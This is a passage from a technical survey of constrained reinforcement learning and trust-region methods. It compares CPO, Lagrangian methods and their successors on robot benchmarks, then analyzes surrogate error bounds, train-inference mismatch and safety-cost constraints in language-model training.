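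Sampling error can easily be the largest of these errors. If the skipping agent records 1,000 episodes, its measured hazard rate has a standard error of 0.004, which is larger than the gap of 0.0031 between the true rate and the limit. If the measured rate is one standard error too low, the remaining allowance looks more than twice as large as it is. Reducing the standard error to 0.0001, the size of the surrogate's error in this example, would take about 1.7 million episodes.

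A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much the estimates of cost advantage rely on recorded costs rather than on the critic. Achiam and colleagues found that on their more complex robots, a value of 1, which relies on recorded costs throughout, greatly overstated the size of the cost gradient and led CPO to take unsafe steps. An overstated gradient is dangerous when the policy is already over the limit, because it makes a small correction seem sufficient. Values of 0.5 and 0.92 both worked. They reduce the noise in the estimates but let in more of the critic's errors.

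### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on Circle, the running task with a safe strip described earlier, and on Gather, where the agent receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and a cost of 1 for each bomb. They trained a point mass and a four-legged robot on both tasks and a simple humanoid on Circle, with five or ten random seeds.

On both point-mass tasks, CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit, and on the other three it stayed close. These results are better than the theory could promise, given that the worst-case bound permits violations larger than any that could occur. But in every task except the point mass's Gather, the cost that CPO limited, and that these results describe, was not the plain cost. Achiam and colleagues had added a second term:

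$$C^+(s,a,s')=C(s,a,s')+\Delta(s,a,s').$$

$\Delta$ is the probability, according to a small network trained alongside the policy, that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 for the point mass, 20 for the robots). Adding it to the cost is called cost shaping. Since $\Delta$ is never negative, a limit on $C^+$ is stricter than the same limit on $C$. The term also spreads the cost over more states, so a robot incurs some cost when it is heading for the edge of the strip. Under $C$ alone, it incurs none until it crosses the edge, so a batch with few crossings contains little information about how to avoid them.

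An ablation compared the plain cost of CPO trained with and without the extra term. Without the term, CPO came close to satisfying the limit but still violated it somewhat. Adding the term removed almost all of the remaining violation. Because the term both makes the limit stricter and smooths the cost signal, the ablation does not show which of these effects reduced the violation.

One simpler alternative to CPO is to multiply the cost by a fixed coefficient and subtract it from the reward. In experiments with the four-legged robot on the Circle task, a coefficient of 1 produced a policy with very high costs, while a coefficient of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward. CPO doesn't require choosing a fixed coefficient because it recomputes the coefficient at each update.

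A primal-dual method, which gradually raises the penalty on cost while the measured cost is above the limit, usually satisfied the limit by the end of training but not throughout. On the same task, its cost was acceptable until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose sharply. Based on these experiments, CPO appeared to be the better way to enforce a limit during training.

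### Safety Gym

Two years later, a larger comparison in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) reversed that ranking. The paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes boxes among hazards. The robots are Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo, and the layout changes every episode. Each step with an unsafe interaction incurs a cost of 1, episodes last 1,000 steps, and the cost limit was 25 per episode. The team, which included CPO's lead author, Achiam, trained five methods on 18 environments with three random seeds each.

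The five methods were PPO and TRPO without any constraint, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, and CPO without the predicted-failure term. The Lagrangian versions adjust the penalty on cost using the primal-dual method. Ray and colleagues divided each result by that of unconstrained PPO, so a violation of 1 means a policy exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did, and 0 means it stayed within the limit.

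| Method | Return, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Cost rate over training, all 18 | Return, Doggo | Violation, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 | 1.065 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

CPO's violation of the cost limit was more than half as large as that of a method that did not account for cost. The two Lagrangian methods almost eliminated the violation but earned much less reward. Their cost rate over all of training was also less than half of CPO's.

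On Doggo, CPO violated the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO. TRPO is the fairer baseline because CPO without its cost constraint is essentially TRPO, and CPO's violation was about 30 percent smaller than TRPO's. Both Lagrangian methods satisfied the limit on Doggo, but these results are hard to count as successes because both methods earned almost no return, and a robot that has not learned its task has few occasions to run into hazards. The comparison on the Point robot is more informative. TRPO-Lagrangian had a violation of 0.014 and a return of 0.565, while CPO had a violation of 0.353 and a return of 1.005.

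### Whether approximation error explains the violations

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors, and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. TRPO-Lagrangian also uses a surrogate, a finite batch, a learned critic and the conjugate gradient method, and it nearly satisfied the limit. If approximation error caused CPO's violations, the reason must lie in how CPO uses its approximations. CPO sets the weight on cost from a prediction, whereas the Lagrangian methods set it from past measurements.

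A single bad prediction would not keep the cost above the limit, because CPO measures its cost again before every update. If the cost is over the limit, the next step has to bring the predicted cost back within it or at least reduce it. The cost can stay high only if the predictions are wrong in the same direction update after update, or if the recovery steps fail to lower the true cost as much as they should. Ray and colleagues recorded return, cost and cost rate, but a direct test of the predictions would have compared each update's predicted cost with the cost the new policy then incurred.

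At least three rival causes remain open.

Ray and colleagues set each method's parameters by hand and caution that the results do not show any method's best possible performance. CPO's unsafe steps under one choice of advantage parameter had already shown that it is sensitive to such settings.

In the 2017 CPO experiments, adding a predicted-failure term to the cost removed most of the remaining violation, but Ray and colleagues left this term out of their Safety Gym experiments. Its absence probably does not fully explain the violations they found, because CPO came close to the limit without it on the 2017 tasks. The term may matter more in Safety Gym, where the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard.

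Sampling noise may help explain why CPO's cost stays above the limit. CPO selects its step and tests it on the same batch, which favors steps whose cost the batch understates. Without this selection effect, noise in the measured cost should push some updates too high and others too low, not produce a steady excess. Each update used only 30 episodes (30,000 steps) for the Point and Car robots and 60 episodes for Doggo. In the 2017 experiments, CPO tracked the limit almost exactly on two tasks, which had roughly 800 to 1,000 and 3,300 episodes per update, while the other tasks had between 50 and 200. The two tasks with more episodes also had the simplest agent, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

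Repeating the runs with far more data per update would have separated sampling noise from the surrogate's own error, as Ilyas and colleagues did for TRPO's reward.

### Correcting the price from measured cost

A Lagrangian method maximizes $J_R(\pi)-\nu\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$ and changes the price $\nu$ after each batch:

$$\nu_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \nu_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. The price rises while the measured cost is above the limit, falls while it is below, and settles only when the two agree.

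Suppose that the surrogate understates the cost of every update by 5 and the limit is 25. CPO chooses a policy with a predicted cost of 25, but its true cost is 30. At the next update, CPO measures the 30, recomputes its multiplier from scratch, and again predicts 25 and gets 30. A Lagrangian method instead keeps raising its multiplier until the measured cost falls to 25, even though the surrogate is as wrong as before. Controllers that add up past errors work the same way, and can correct a constant error without a model of its source.

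The same accumulation causes the overshoot. The multiplier rises only after a violation has occurred, and it rises slowly. Suppose a robot learns a faster gait, and keeping that gait within the limit requires a multiplier of 2, but the current value is 0.5. With $\eta=0.01$, the value that Achiam and colleagues used, a cost of 10 above the limit raises the multiplier by 0.1 per update, so the violation lasts about 15 updates. When the cost returns to the limit, the multiplier is at its highest and keeps pushing the cost down. The policy becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the cycle can begin again.

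A larger $\eta$ shortens the delay but makes the method overcorrect. With an initial Lagrange multiplier of 1,000, the primal-dual method satisfied the limit on the point-mass tasks, but its return could drop substantially. A high initial multiplier would not have prevented the later spike either, because the multiplier can fall while the cost is below the limit, before the agent discovers a new risky behavior.

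The overshoot is mostly a nuisance if a system finishes training in simulation before it acts in the real world, but it is a serious fault if the system learns in the real world.

### Removing layers of approximation

Three later methods each change a different part of CPO. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCPO, which splits the update into an ordinary TRPO step for reward and a second step that projects the result to the nearest policy satisfying the linearized cost constraint. The projection always has a solution, so PCPO needs no separate recovery step and can improve reward while it corrects a violation.

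PCPO uses the same linearized constraint as CPO, and its worst-case bound is also the same when the current policy is within the limit. When the current policy is over the limit, PCPO's bound is looser because it replaces the radius $\delta$ with $\delta+c^2/(2s)$, where the added term is the apparent distance to the limit. CPO's recovery step stops at the edge of the trust region, but PCPO's projection can cover the whole apparent distance in one step. This corrects the violation faster, but it relies on the linearization far from the current policy, where it is least reliable.

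Across robot and traffic-control tasks with five runs each, Yang and colleagues report that PCPO had on average 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and about 15 percent more reward. They used a KL radius of $10^{-4}$ for every method, a hundred times smaller than in the original CPO experiments. Linearization error shrinks roughly in proportion to the KL radius, so it was probably about a hundred times smaller too. CPO's recovery steps become very short at that radius, so the comparison favors a method that recovers quickly and gives little evidence of how either method performs when the approximation error is large.

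Zhang and colleagues' method, FOCOPS, removes the linearization and the matrix inversion. It first solves CPO's surrogate problem over all possible policies instead of over network weights, where the solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\lambda\big[A_R(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Under $\pi^*$, actions become more likely if their reward advantage exceeds $\nu$ times their cost advantage, and less likely otherwise. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate $\pi^*$. In theory, the constraints determine $\lambda$ and $\nu$, but solving for them takes too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues fix $\lambda$ in advance and adjust $\nu$ based on the measured cost. FOCOPS therefore works as a Lagrangian method in practice, and it adds a new error, the mismatch between $\pi^*$ and the policy the network learns.

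It also drops a sampled state from the gradient once the policy at that state has moved more than $\delta$ from the current one. A limit on the average change could miss a large change in the warehouse robot's rarely visited aisle, whereas this limit applies to each sampled state. It still protects only states that appear in the batch, and it stops pushing the policy further away at those states without pulling it back.

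Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) object in *CUP* that CPO and PCPO replace the surrogate with linear and quadratic approximations without any theory of how large the resulting error is. Their Conservative Update Policy keeps PCPO's two steps, improvement and then projection, but optimizes the surrogate directly with gradient updates. They also derive performance bounds for the kind of advantage estimate that practical methods use, whereas earlier bounds assumed exact advantages.

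The three methods improve the solution of the surrogate problem, but they still use the old policy's state distribution rather than the new one's. CPO already caught much of the error in its own solution with a line search.

### The comparison in 2026

In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) compared twelve methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer benchmark with navigation tasks like Safety Gym's and locomotion tasks that penalize excessive speed. The cost limit was again 25, with five seeds per task. The table gives the return and cost on seven of the tasks near the end of training for CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and their own method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO).

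| Task | CPO: return / cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return / cost | CSPO: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 / 18.3 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
| Hopper | 1,639 / 28.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| PointGoal | 22.6 / 26.9 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
| PointButton | 7.0 / 25.0 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.7 / 27.4 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
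| CarButton | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.70 / 23.4 |

CPO still exceeded the limit on four of these tasks, but by a large amount only on CarButton and by no more than about 3 on the other three. This is a much milder failure than in 2019, though the difficulty levels may differ and the two studies report violations on different scales. CPO used the same surrogate and linearization in both studies. Larger batches don't explain the difference either, since each update in 2026 used 20,000 steps, fewer than in 2019. This makes it more likely that tuning or implementation caused much of the 2019 result.

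The same experiments cast doubt on linearization as the main problem. FOCOPS, which avoids it, ended at a cost of 30.8 on PointGoal and 31.0 on CarGoal, further over the limit than CPO. CUP ended at 30.1 on PointButton, where CPO was at the limit. PCPO had a lower return (19.8) than CPO on PointGoal, at about the same cost (27.1).

C-TRPO, a 2025 method by Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, changes the trust region so that it should contain only safe policies. But it uses a first-order estimate of the change in cost, so the region can include unsafe policies when that estimate is wrong. In Belouadah and colleagues' runs, its cost stayed well under the limit on Ant and Humanoid but reached 34.8 on CarButton.

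CSPO keeps the Lagrangian price and adds a correction that acts at once. When the cost is over the limit by an amount $e$, the linearization puts the nearest acceptable policy at a distance of $e$ divided by the length of the cost gradient. CSPO uses this to raise the price temporarily:

$$\nu_{\text{eff}}=\nu+\alpha\,\frac{e}{\|b\|^2},$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the cost is 10 over the limit and the gradient has length 2, the price rises by $2.5\alpha$. If the gradient has length 20, it rises by only $0.025\alpha$, because a steep cost responds to a small push. The extra term vanishes as soon as the surrogate cost is within the limit, and so does not change which policies solve the constrained problem.

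CSPO with $\alpha=0$ is PPO-Lagrangian, so comparing these two methods gives the cleanest comparison. After a violation on PointGoal, CSPO took an average of 3.1 epochs to return to the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian took 7.1. On Ant, they took 5.2 and 14.0 epochs, respectively. CSPO ended under the limit on all nine tasks, but it did not prevent violations during training. On Ant, it had about as many violations per run as PPO-Lagrangian (123 compared with 122).

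The results for return are less one-sided. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, FOCOPS earned 2,871 within the cost limit, while CSPO earned 2,008. Belouadah and colleagues also set $\alpha$ separately for navigation (0.3) and locomotion (0.85), while the other methods kept one setting throughout. CSPO's correction depends on an accurate cost gradient, which they warn becomes noisy when costs are sparse or change abruptly, as when the cost is a rare accident.

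## Trust regions for language models and long outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning on text, each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the response is usually scored only when it is complete. A model that reasons through a problem may write thousands of tokens, so surrogate errors that are negligible at each token can add up over the whole response.

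### The surrogate for a whole response

Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the responses and $\pi$ the policy in training. For token $y_t$ in state $s_t$, the importance ratio is $\rho_t=\pi(y_t\mid s_t)/\mu(y_t\mid s_t)$. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the expected score of $\pi$ over responses of $T$ tokens is exactly

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\Big].$$

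This formula has high variance. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 4,096 tokens, the sum has a standard deviation of 3.2. A change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the product by about 25, so a handful of responses would dominate every batch.

Training methods therefore add the changes in the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios:

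$$L(\pi)=J(\mu)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big].$$

Zheng, Lin and colleagues derive this as a first-order approximation in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team. They write each ratio as 1 plus a small number, expand the product and drop every term that contains two or more of the small numbers.

Let $F_t=\rho_{t+1}\rho_{t+2}\cdots\rho_T$ be the importance ratio of all tokens after token $t$, with $F_T=1$. An algebraic identity then gives the dropped terms exactly:

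$$\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T=1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}F_t\,(\rho_t-1).$$

For two tokens it reads $\rho_1\rho_2=1+\rho_2(\rho_1-1)+(\rho_2-1)$. Each token's change should carry the factor $F_t$, which the surrogate sets to 1. The approximation error is therefore

$$J(\pi)-L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(F_t-1)(\rho_t-1)\Big].$$

This is the same error that the performance difference identity gives, written in terms of what follows a token instead of what precedes it. For example, when the agent that skips confirmations raises its skipping probability from 0.01 to 0.5, each skip has a ratio of 50. The old policy skips twice with probability 0.0001, so the error is $0.0001\times49\times49=0.2401$, as before.

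The omitted factor can be very large for a long response. Suppose a 1,000-token response does harm only if the model stays on a harmful course at every token, and the probability of doing so is 0.9863 per token. The harm rate is then about one in a million. An update raises the per-token probability to 0.9961, a KL divergence of 0.0076 nats per token, which is within the radius of 0.01 used in the robot experiments. The ratio of new to old probability is now about 1.01 at every token of a harmful response. The surrogate adds a thousand increases of 0.01 and predicts that harm becomes 11 times as likely, or about one in 90,000. The true factor is $1.01^{1000}\approx21{,}000$, which makes the harm rate about one in fifty.

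### Why the generating and trained models differ

Before the first update on a batch, $\mu$ and $\pi$ have the same weights, so they should be the same policy. In practice, they differ because one program generates the text and another computes the gradients.

The inference engine, the program that generates responses, is built for speed and often uses lower numerical precision than the training program. Even at equal precision, computers round after each addition, so two programs that add the same numbers in different orders get slightly different results. These differences change the token probabilities and accumulate as the response grows.

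Many large models also use a mixture of experts, in which a router activates only a few parts of the network, called experts, for each token. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the router picks. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a token with a probability of 0.9 in one engine and 0.001 in the other, a factor of 900.

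Stale weights are the remaining source of mismatch. Generation is slow, so engineers split a large batch of responses into several updates, and by the last update the model differs from the one that wrote the responses. Some systems also generate and train at the same time, which leaves the generating model several updates behind. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that making the generation and training engines agree numerically does not reduce staleness.

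Zheng and colleagues write the importance ratio as the product of an engine mismatch and a staleness term. They also study routing replay, which reuses recorded expert choices during training so that the router cannot cause sudden jumps in the ratio. Replay brings the ratios closer to 1, but it trains a slightly different policy, because the current router might have chosen other experts. *PR2* (2026) adds that the recorded choices go stale as the router learns.

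The Qwen team tested these ideas on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 4,096 mathematics problems, generating in 8-bit precision and training in 16-bit. With one update per batch, training was most stable with a plain policy gradient that used importance ratios to correct for the engine mismatch. Without the correction, training soon collapsed. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless it used both clipping and routing replay.

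However, stable training is only an indirect test of the approximation. One variant divided each response's gradient by the response's length, so it no longer approximated the true objective. It still trained stably, but reached a lower score.

Because the training and inference engines don't match exactly, the surrogate's prediction in a safety check can be wrong even before the policy changes. A guarantee about the policy in the training engine also may not hold in the inference engine, which runs the version that users interact with.

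### How the bounds grow with length

Li and colleagues bound the surrogate's error for scores between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest KL divergence at any token in any context, and $\varepsilon$ the largest total variation distance. The new policy's choice at one token changes the expected score by at most $2\varepsilon$. Each earlier token can shift the distribution of contexts by at most $\varepsilon$, so by token $t$ the shift is at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$. Multiplying the two, with a further factor of 2, and summing over the response gives the classical bound:

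$$|J(\pi)-L(\pi)|\le 2T(T-1)\varepsilon^2\le T(T-1)\,\delta.$$

For 4,096 tokens and $\delta=10^{-4}$, this is 1,677, although the score cannot exceed 1.

The first improvement measures the shift in contexts by KL divergence, which adds up from token to token and is at most $(t-1)\delta$ by token $t$. Pinsker's inequality then limits the shift in total variation distance to $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$, which grows with the square root of the length. Li and colleagues tighten the result further by assuming limits on the divergence over the whole response.

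| Bound | Formula | Further assumptions | Value for 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T(T-1)\delta$ | None | 1,677 |
| Square-root shift | $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\delta$ | None | 35.0 |
| Total KL | $2T\sqrt{\delta D_{KL}}$ | $D_{KL}=0.01$ over the whole response | 8.2 |
| Total variation | $4T\varepsilon D_{TV}$ | $\varepsilon=0.005$ and $D_{TV}=0.05$ over the whole response | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues describe the last figure as a 409-fold improvement, but part of that comes from the extra assumptions. With $\varepsilon=0.005$, the classical bound falls to 839, so the gain at the same token-level distance is about 205-fold. The total KL of 0.01 is also a strong assumption, since 4,096 tokens at the permitted maximum would add up to 0.41.

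A bound of 4.1 is still vacuous. Under a harm limit of 0.02, an update would pass only if its predicted harm rate were below about −4. The formulas give useful values for smaller changes. The square-root bound falls to 1 at a maximum token KL of about $3\times10^{-6}$, and to 0.01 at about $3\times10^{-8}$.

The assumptions behind the last row imply a much stronger guarantee for a safety limit. If the total variation distance between the two distributions of whole responses is 0.05, then by definition no event's probability differs by more than 0.05 between them. So if the generating policy does harm in 1 percent of responses, the new policy does harm in at most 6 percent, whatever the surrogate predicts. This guarantee is of little use for reward, because it does not distinguish an improvement from a loss, but a safety limit requires only an upper bound.

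Pinsker's inequality can guarantee that an update raises the harm rate by no more than 0.01 only if the update is very small. The total KL must stay below 0.0002 nats, or about $5\times10^{-8}$ nats per token over 4,096 tokens.

Real training moves the policy much further. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on responses that were about four updates old. Its estimate of the KL divergence, which understates the true value, averaged about $6.7\times10^{-4}$ nats per token late in training, which is higher than the maximum assumed in the table. Over 4,096 tokens, that average would add up to about 2.8 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to limit anything.

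### The worst single token

Every bound in the table contains the largest divergence at any token, and Li and colleagues prove that a small total KL does not limit this divergence. Suppose the two policies differ by 1 nat in one context, which the generating policy reaches with probability $p$, and are identical everywhere else. The largest divergence is 1 nat, but the total is $p$ nats. Making the context rarer brings the total arbitrarily close to zero without changing the largest divergence, so the total alone cannot bound it.

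The proof concerns what the bounds can certify. In its example, the surrogate makes no error, because the two policies differ only in one rare context and reach it equally often. A large error needs a second change that leads the model into the rare context, as in the warehouse robot example. That update's average KL per decision was small, but it added up to 0.99 nats per trip, large enough for a check on the total to detect.

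PPO's clipping cannot limit the probability ratio of the worst token, because its objective leaves very large ratios unclipped when the advantage is negative. This lets training quickly suppress a bad action that has become too likely. But when the ratio reaches 900 because a token was routed to different experts, the large gradient is a response to numerical noise.

Masking an outlying token removes its term from the gradient and so avoids that surge. But it doesn't change the two policies, so the largest divergence between them stays the same and the bound still fails. The masked token also remains in the text, where it affects every token that follows.

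Hu and colleagues compared token-level and response-level limits on a small mathematics model, applying the same divergence measure and threshold of 0.001 to single tokens and to the average of each response. Discarding whole responses whose average exceeded the threshold kept training stable for 2,160 steps. Masking single tokens that exceeded it led to a collapse by step 1,237, when accuracy on a competition benchmark had fallen from 51.9 to 26.3 percent. The experiment doesn't show that every token mask fails, because the two rules were not equally strict: an average can stay below 0.001 while many single tokens exceed it.

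### Discarding whole responses

Li and colleagues' method, Trust Region Masking (TRM), computes the KL divergence between the two policies at every token of a response. If the largest value exceeds a threshold, the whole response contributes nothing to the gradient. A variant tests the average over the response instead.

The guarantee holds only if the divergence stays below the threshold in every context the model can reach, including those missing from the batch, and masking cannot ensure this. Li and colleagues point out that TRM rejects nothing and is redundant when the condition holds, and that masking does not repair the invalid bound when it fails. A high acceptance rate also does not show that the masked surrogate is close to the full one, because the few rejected responses tend to have the largest importance ratios.

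This leaves masking with two uses: removing the responses most likely to produce destructive gradients, and checking the assumption behind the bound through its acceptance rate. Li and colleagues treat a rate near 1 as evidence for the assumption and recommend keeping the rate above 70 percent.

A 70 percent acceptance rate is far too low for a safety guarantee, because the condition must hold in every reachable context and a single rejected response shows that it doesn't. Even if TRM accepts all 500 responses in a sample, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it would reject fewer than about 0.6 percent of responses in general, and a rare harm could fall entirely within that 0.6 percent.

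Li and colleagues also give a guarantee without the global condition. It subtracts the rejection rate and the total variation distance between whole responses from the predicted improvement. A rejection rate of 30 percent therefore lowers the guaranteed improvement by 0.3 when scores run from 0 to 1. The accepted responses need a separate error bound, which grows exponentially with length. If each token's log-ratio can be as large as 0.01, the exponential factor for 4,096 tokens exceeds $10^{17}$.

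TRM also rejects long responses more often, because each additional token is another chance to cross the threshold. If one token in 10,000 crosses it, independently of the others, TRM accepts 95 percent of 500-token responses but only 66 percent of 4,096-token ones. Li and colleagues propose measures that average over the response to reduce this bias.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME25, the 2025 problems from an American mathematics competition. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common variant of PPO that needs no critic. GRPO generates several responses to each prompt (16 in this case) and scores each against the group's average. They tracked mismatch by comparing the average log-probabilities that the two engines assigned to the same response.

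With PPO clipping, the mismatch grew and the test score fell. With TRM, training stayed stable using a threshold of either 0.05 on the largest token divergence or 0.001 on the average. When Li and colleagues doubled the thresholds, neither rule kept training stable on its own, but using both did.

These results support masking as a way to stabilize training, but they are not evidence about the bound. A maximum of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the worked example, and at that threshold the square-root bound for 4,096 tokens is about 2,600.

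### Alternatives to clipping in 2026

Qi and colleagues' Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) still decides token by token which gradients to block, but it replaces PPO's ratio test. It blocks a token's gradient if the token's distribution has already moved too far and the gradient would push the policy further away. Computing the distance over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about as well.

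For scores up to 1, their theory bounds the error by four times the expected sum of the token-level total variation distances, without using the worst token. With the total KL of 0.01 from Li and colleagues' example, this bound is at most about 18. That is looser than 4.1, but it requires only averages over the generating policy's responses.

To study collapse, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually solve them all. DPPO came close to doing so, while methods without a trust region collapsed despite the very low learning rates usual for language models.

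The reference policy for measuring distance also mattered. DPPO was stable when it measured distance from the policy that generated the text, but collapsed when it used probabilities recomputed from the same weights in the training engine. The Qwen team's algorithm, which uses the recomputed probabilities, also collapsed in this test. The error formula supports measuring from the policy that generated the response, since its ratios compare the new policy with that one.

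Qi and colleagues started from an unstable method and stabilized training by blocking only the updates that penalized a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 did not stabilize training. The blocked updates caused the instability, though they never made up more than 0.5 percent of the total. Updates this rare would barely change an average over all tokens.

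Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, object that DPPO allows the same change at every position. In the error formula, the change at token $t$ is multiplied by the combined change of all later tokens, and an early token has more tokens after it. Their method, Cumulative Prefix-divergence Policy Optimization (CPPO), sets a stricter threshold at the start of a response than at the end. It also keeps a running weighted average of the divergence and, once that average exceeds a budget, allows less change at the next token.

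The methods were compared on four Qwen3 models. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME exams.

| Model | GRPO | TRM, largest token | TRM, average | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.9 | 9.7 | 11.7 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 24.0 | 26.7 | 28.0 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 38.2 | 20.3 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 54.8 |

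CPPO scored highest on all four models. Its comparison with DPPO is the most informative because both methods used the same distance measure and base threshold. Randomly reassigning the position-dependent thresholds to other tokens lowered the score, which supports the argument about early tokens. However, the figures are each method's best score on the test problems during training, and the three AIME sets contain only 90 problems in total, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

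The largest-token version of TRM did worst on the 30B model, which uses a mixture of experts and wrote responses of up to 16,000 tokens. One likely reason is that a single routing switch can disqualify a whole response, and longer responses contain more switches. Hu and colleagues criticize the largest-token rule on similar grounds and test the average instead. After about 5,900 updates, their model solved 33.7 percent of problems from two AIME exams with this test, compared with 30.6 percent without it.

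With the settings for the 1.7B model, CPPO's error bound is eight times tighter than the bound for a uniform threshold, but it is still far from a guarantee. For an 8,000-token response and a maximum score of 1, it permits an error of about 360,000. The theory helps decide where in a response to allow change, but experiments are needed to show whether the total amount of change is acceptable.

### Language models trained under a safety cost

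The studies of TRM, DPPO and CPPO, like those by Zheng, Hu and their colleagues, measure reward, test accuracy and training stability. Most use mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Qi and colleagues also trained two models on conversational data with a learned reward. DPPO raised that reward faster and further than GRPO did, but the training included no separate limit on harm.

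*Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced such a limit to training on human feedback. The method trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on judgments of harmfulness, then maximizes expected reward while keeping expected cost below a threshold. The cost model scores the complete response, and training assigns that score to the last token. The method estimates separate advantages for reward and cost and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier using a moving average of the cost scores. It updates the policy with PPO, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes, so it uses PPO's token-level surrogate.

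Replacing the reward $R(y)$ with a cost $C(y)$ leaves the omitted factor unchanged and scales the bounds by the largest possible cost. A learned cost score may have a wide range, which loosens the bounds in proportion.

A surrogate estimated from sampled responses can miss rare harms entirely. If the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, only harmful responses contribute to the surrogate. In the earlier example, where the harm rate is one in a million, a batch of 1,024 responses has a 99.9 percent chance of containing no harmful ones. If it contains none, the estimated change in cost is zero for every possible update, including the one that raises the harm rate to one in fifty. A cost model that gives graded scores to harmless responses provides some signal, but the constraint then limits the average score, which may not rise with the rate of harm.

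Using GRPO instead of PPO can disable the constraint in another way, because GRPO usually divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) considers a harmful prompt where the reward is $1-p$, with $p$ the estimated probability that the response gives harmful help. Subtracting a penalty of $\lambda p$ leaves $1-(1+\lambda)p$. The standard deviation contains the same factor $1+\lambda$, so the division cancels it, and the multiplier $\lambda$ can keep rising without strengthening the push against harm.

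Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that combining the scores before this division also distorts the balance between reward and several constraints. They instead normalize each score separately and then combine the results. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same for models that control robots. Its experiments set the KL penalty to zero and rely on clipping alone to keep updates small.

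Han's experiments come closest to measuring approximation error for a safety cost. Han trained a small model that reads images and text under limits of 10 percent on harmful help and 10 percent on refusals of harmless requests. The automatic scorer estimated an average refusal probability of 0.18, but a stronger model judging the same responses found a refusal rate of 0.02. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising even though refusals were rare, which made the limit on harmful help harder to meet. After Han corrected the scorer's average, the model gave harmful responses to 4.8 percent of 1,037 adversarial prompts, compared with 7.6 percent without the correction and 8.9 percent under standard GRPO with no limits.

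That experiment measures a scorer's error on existing responses. Nobody appears to have measured the surrogate's own error for a safety cost in language model training. Later variants of Safe RLHF are not designed to fill this gap. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one variant, HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee to address uncertainty from limited data.

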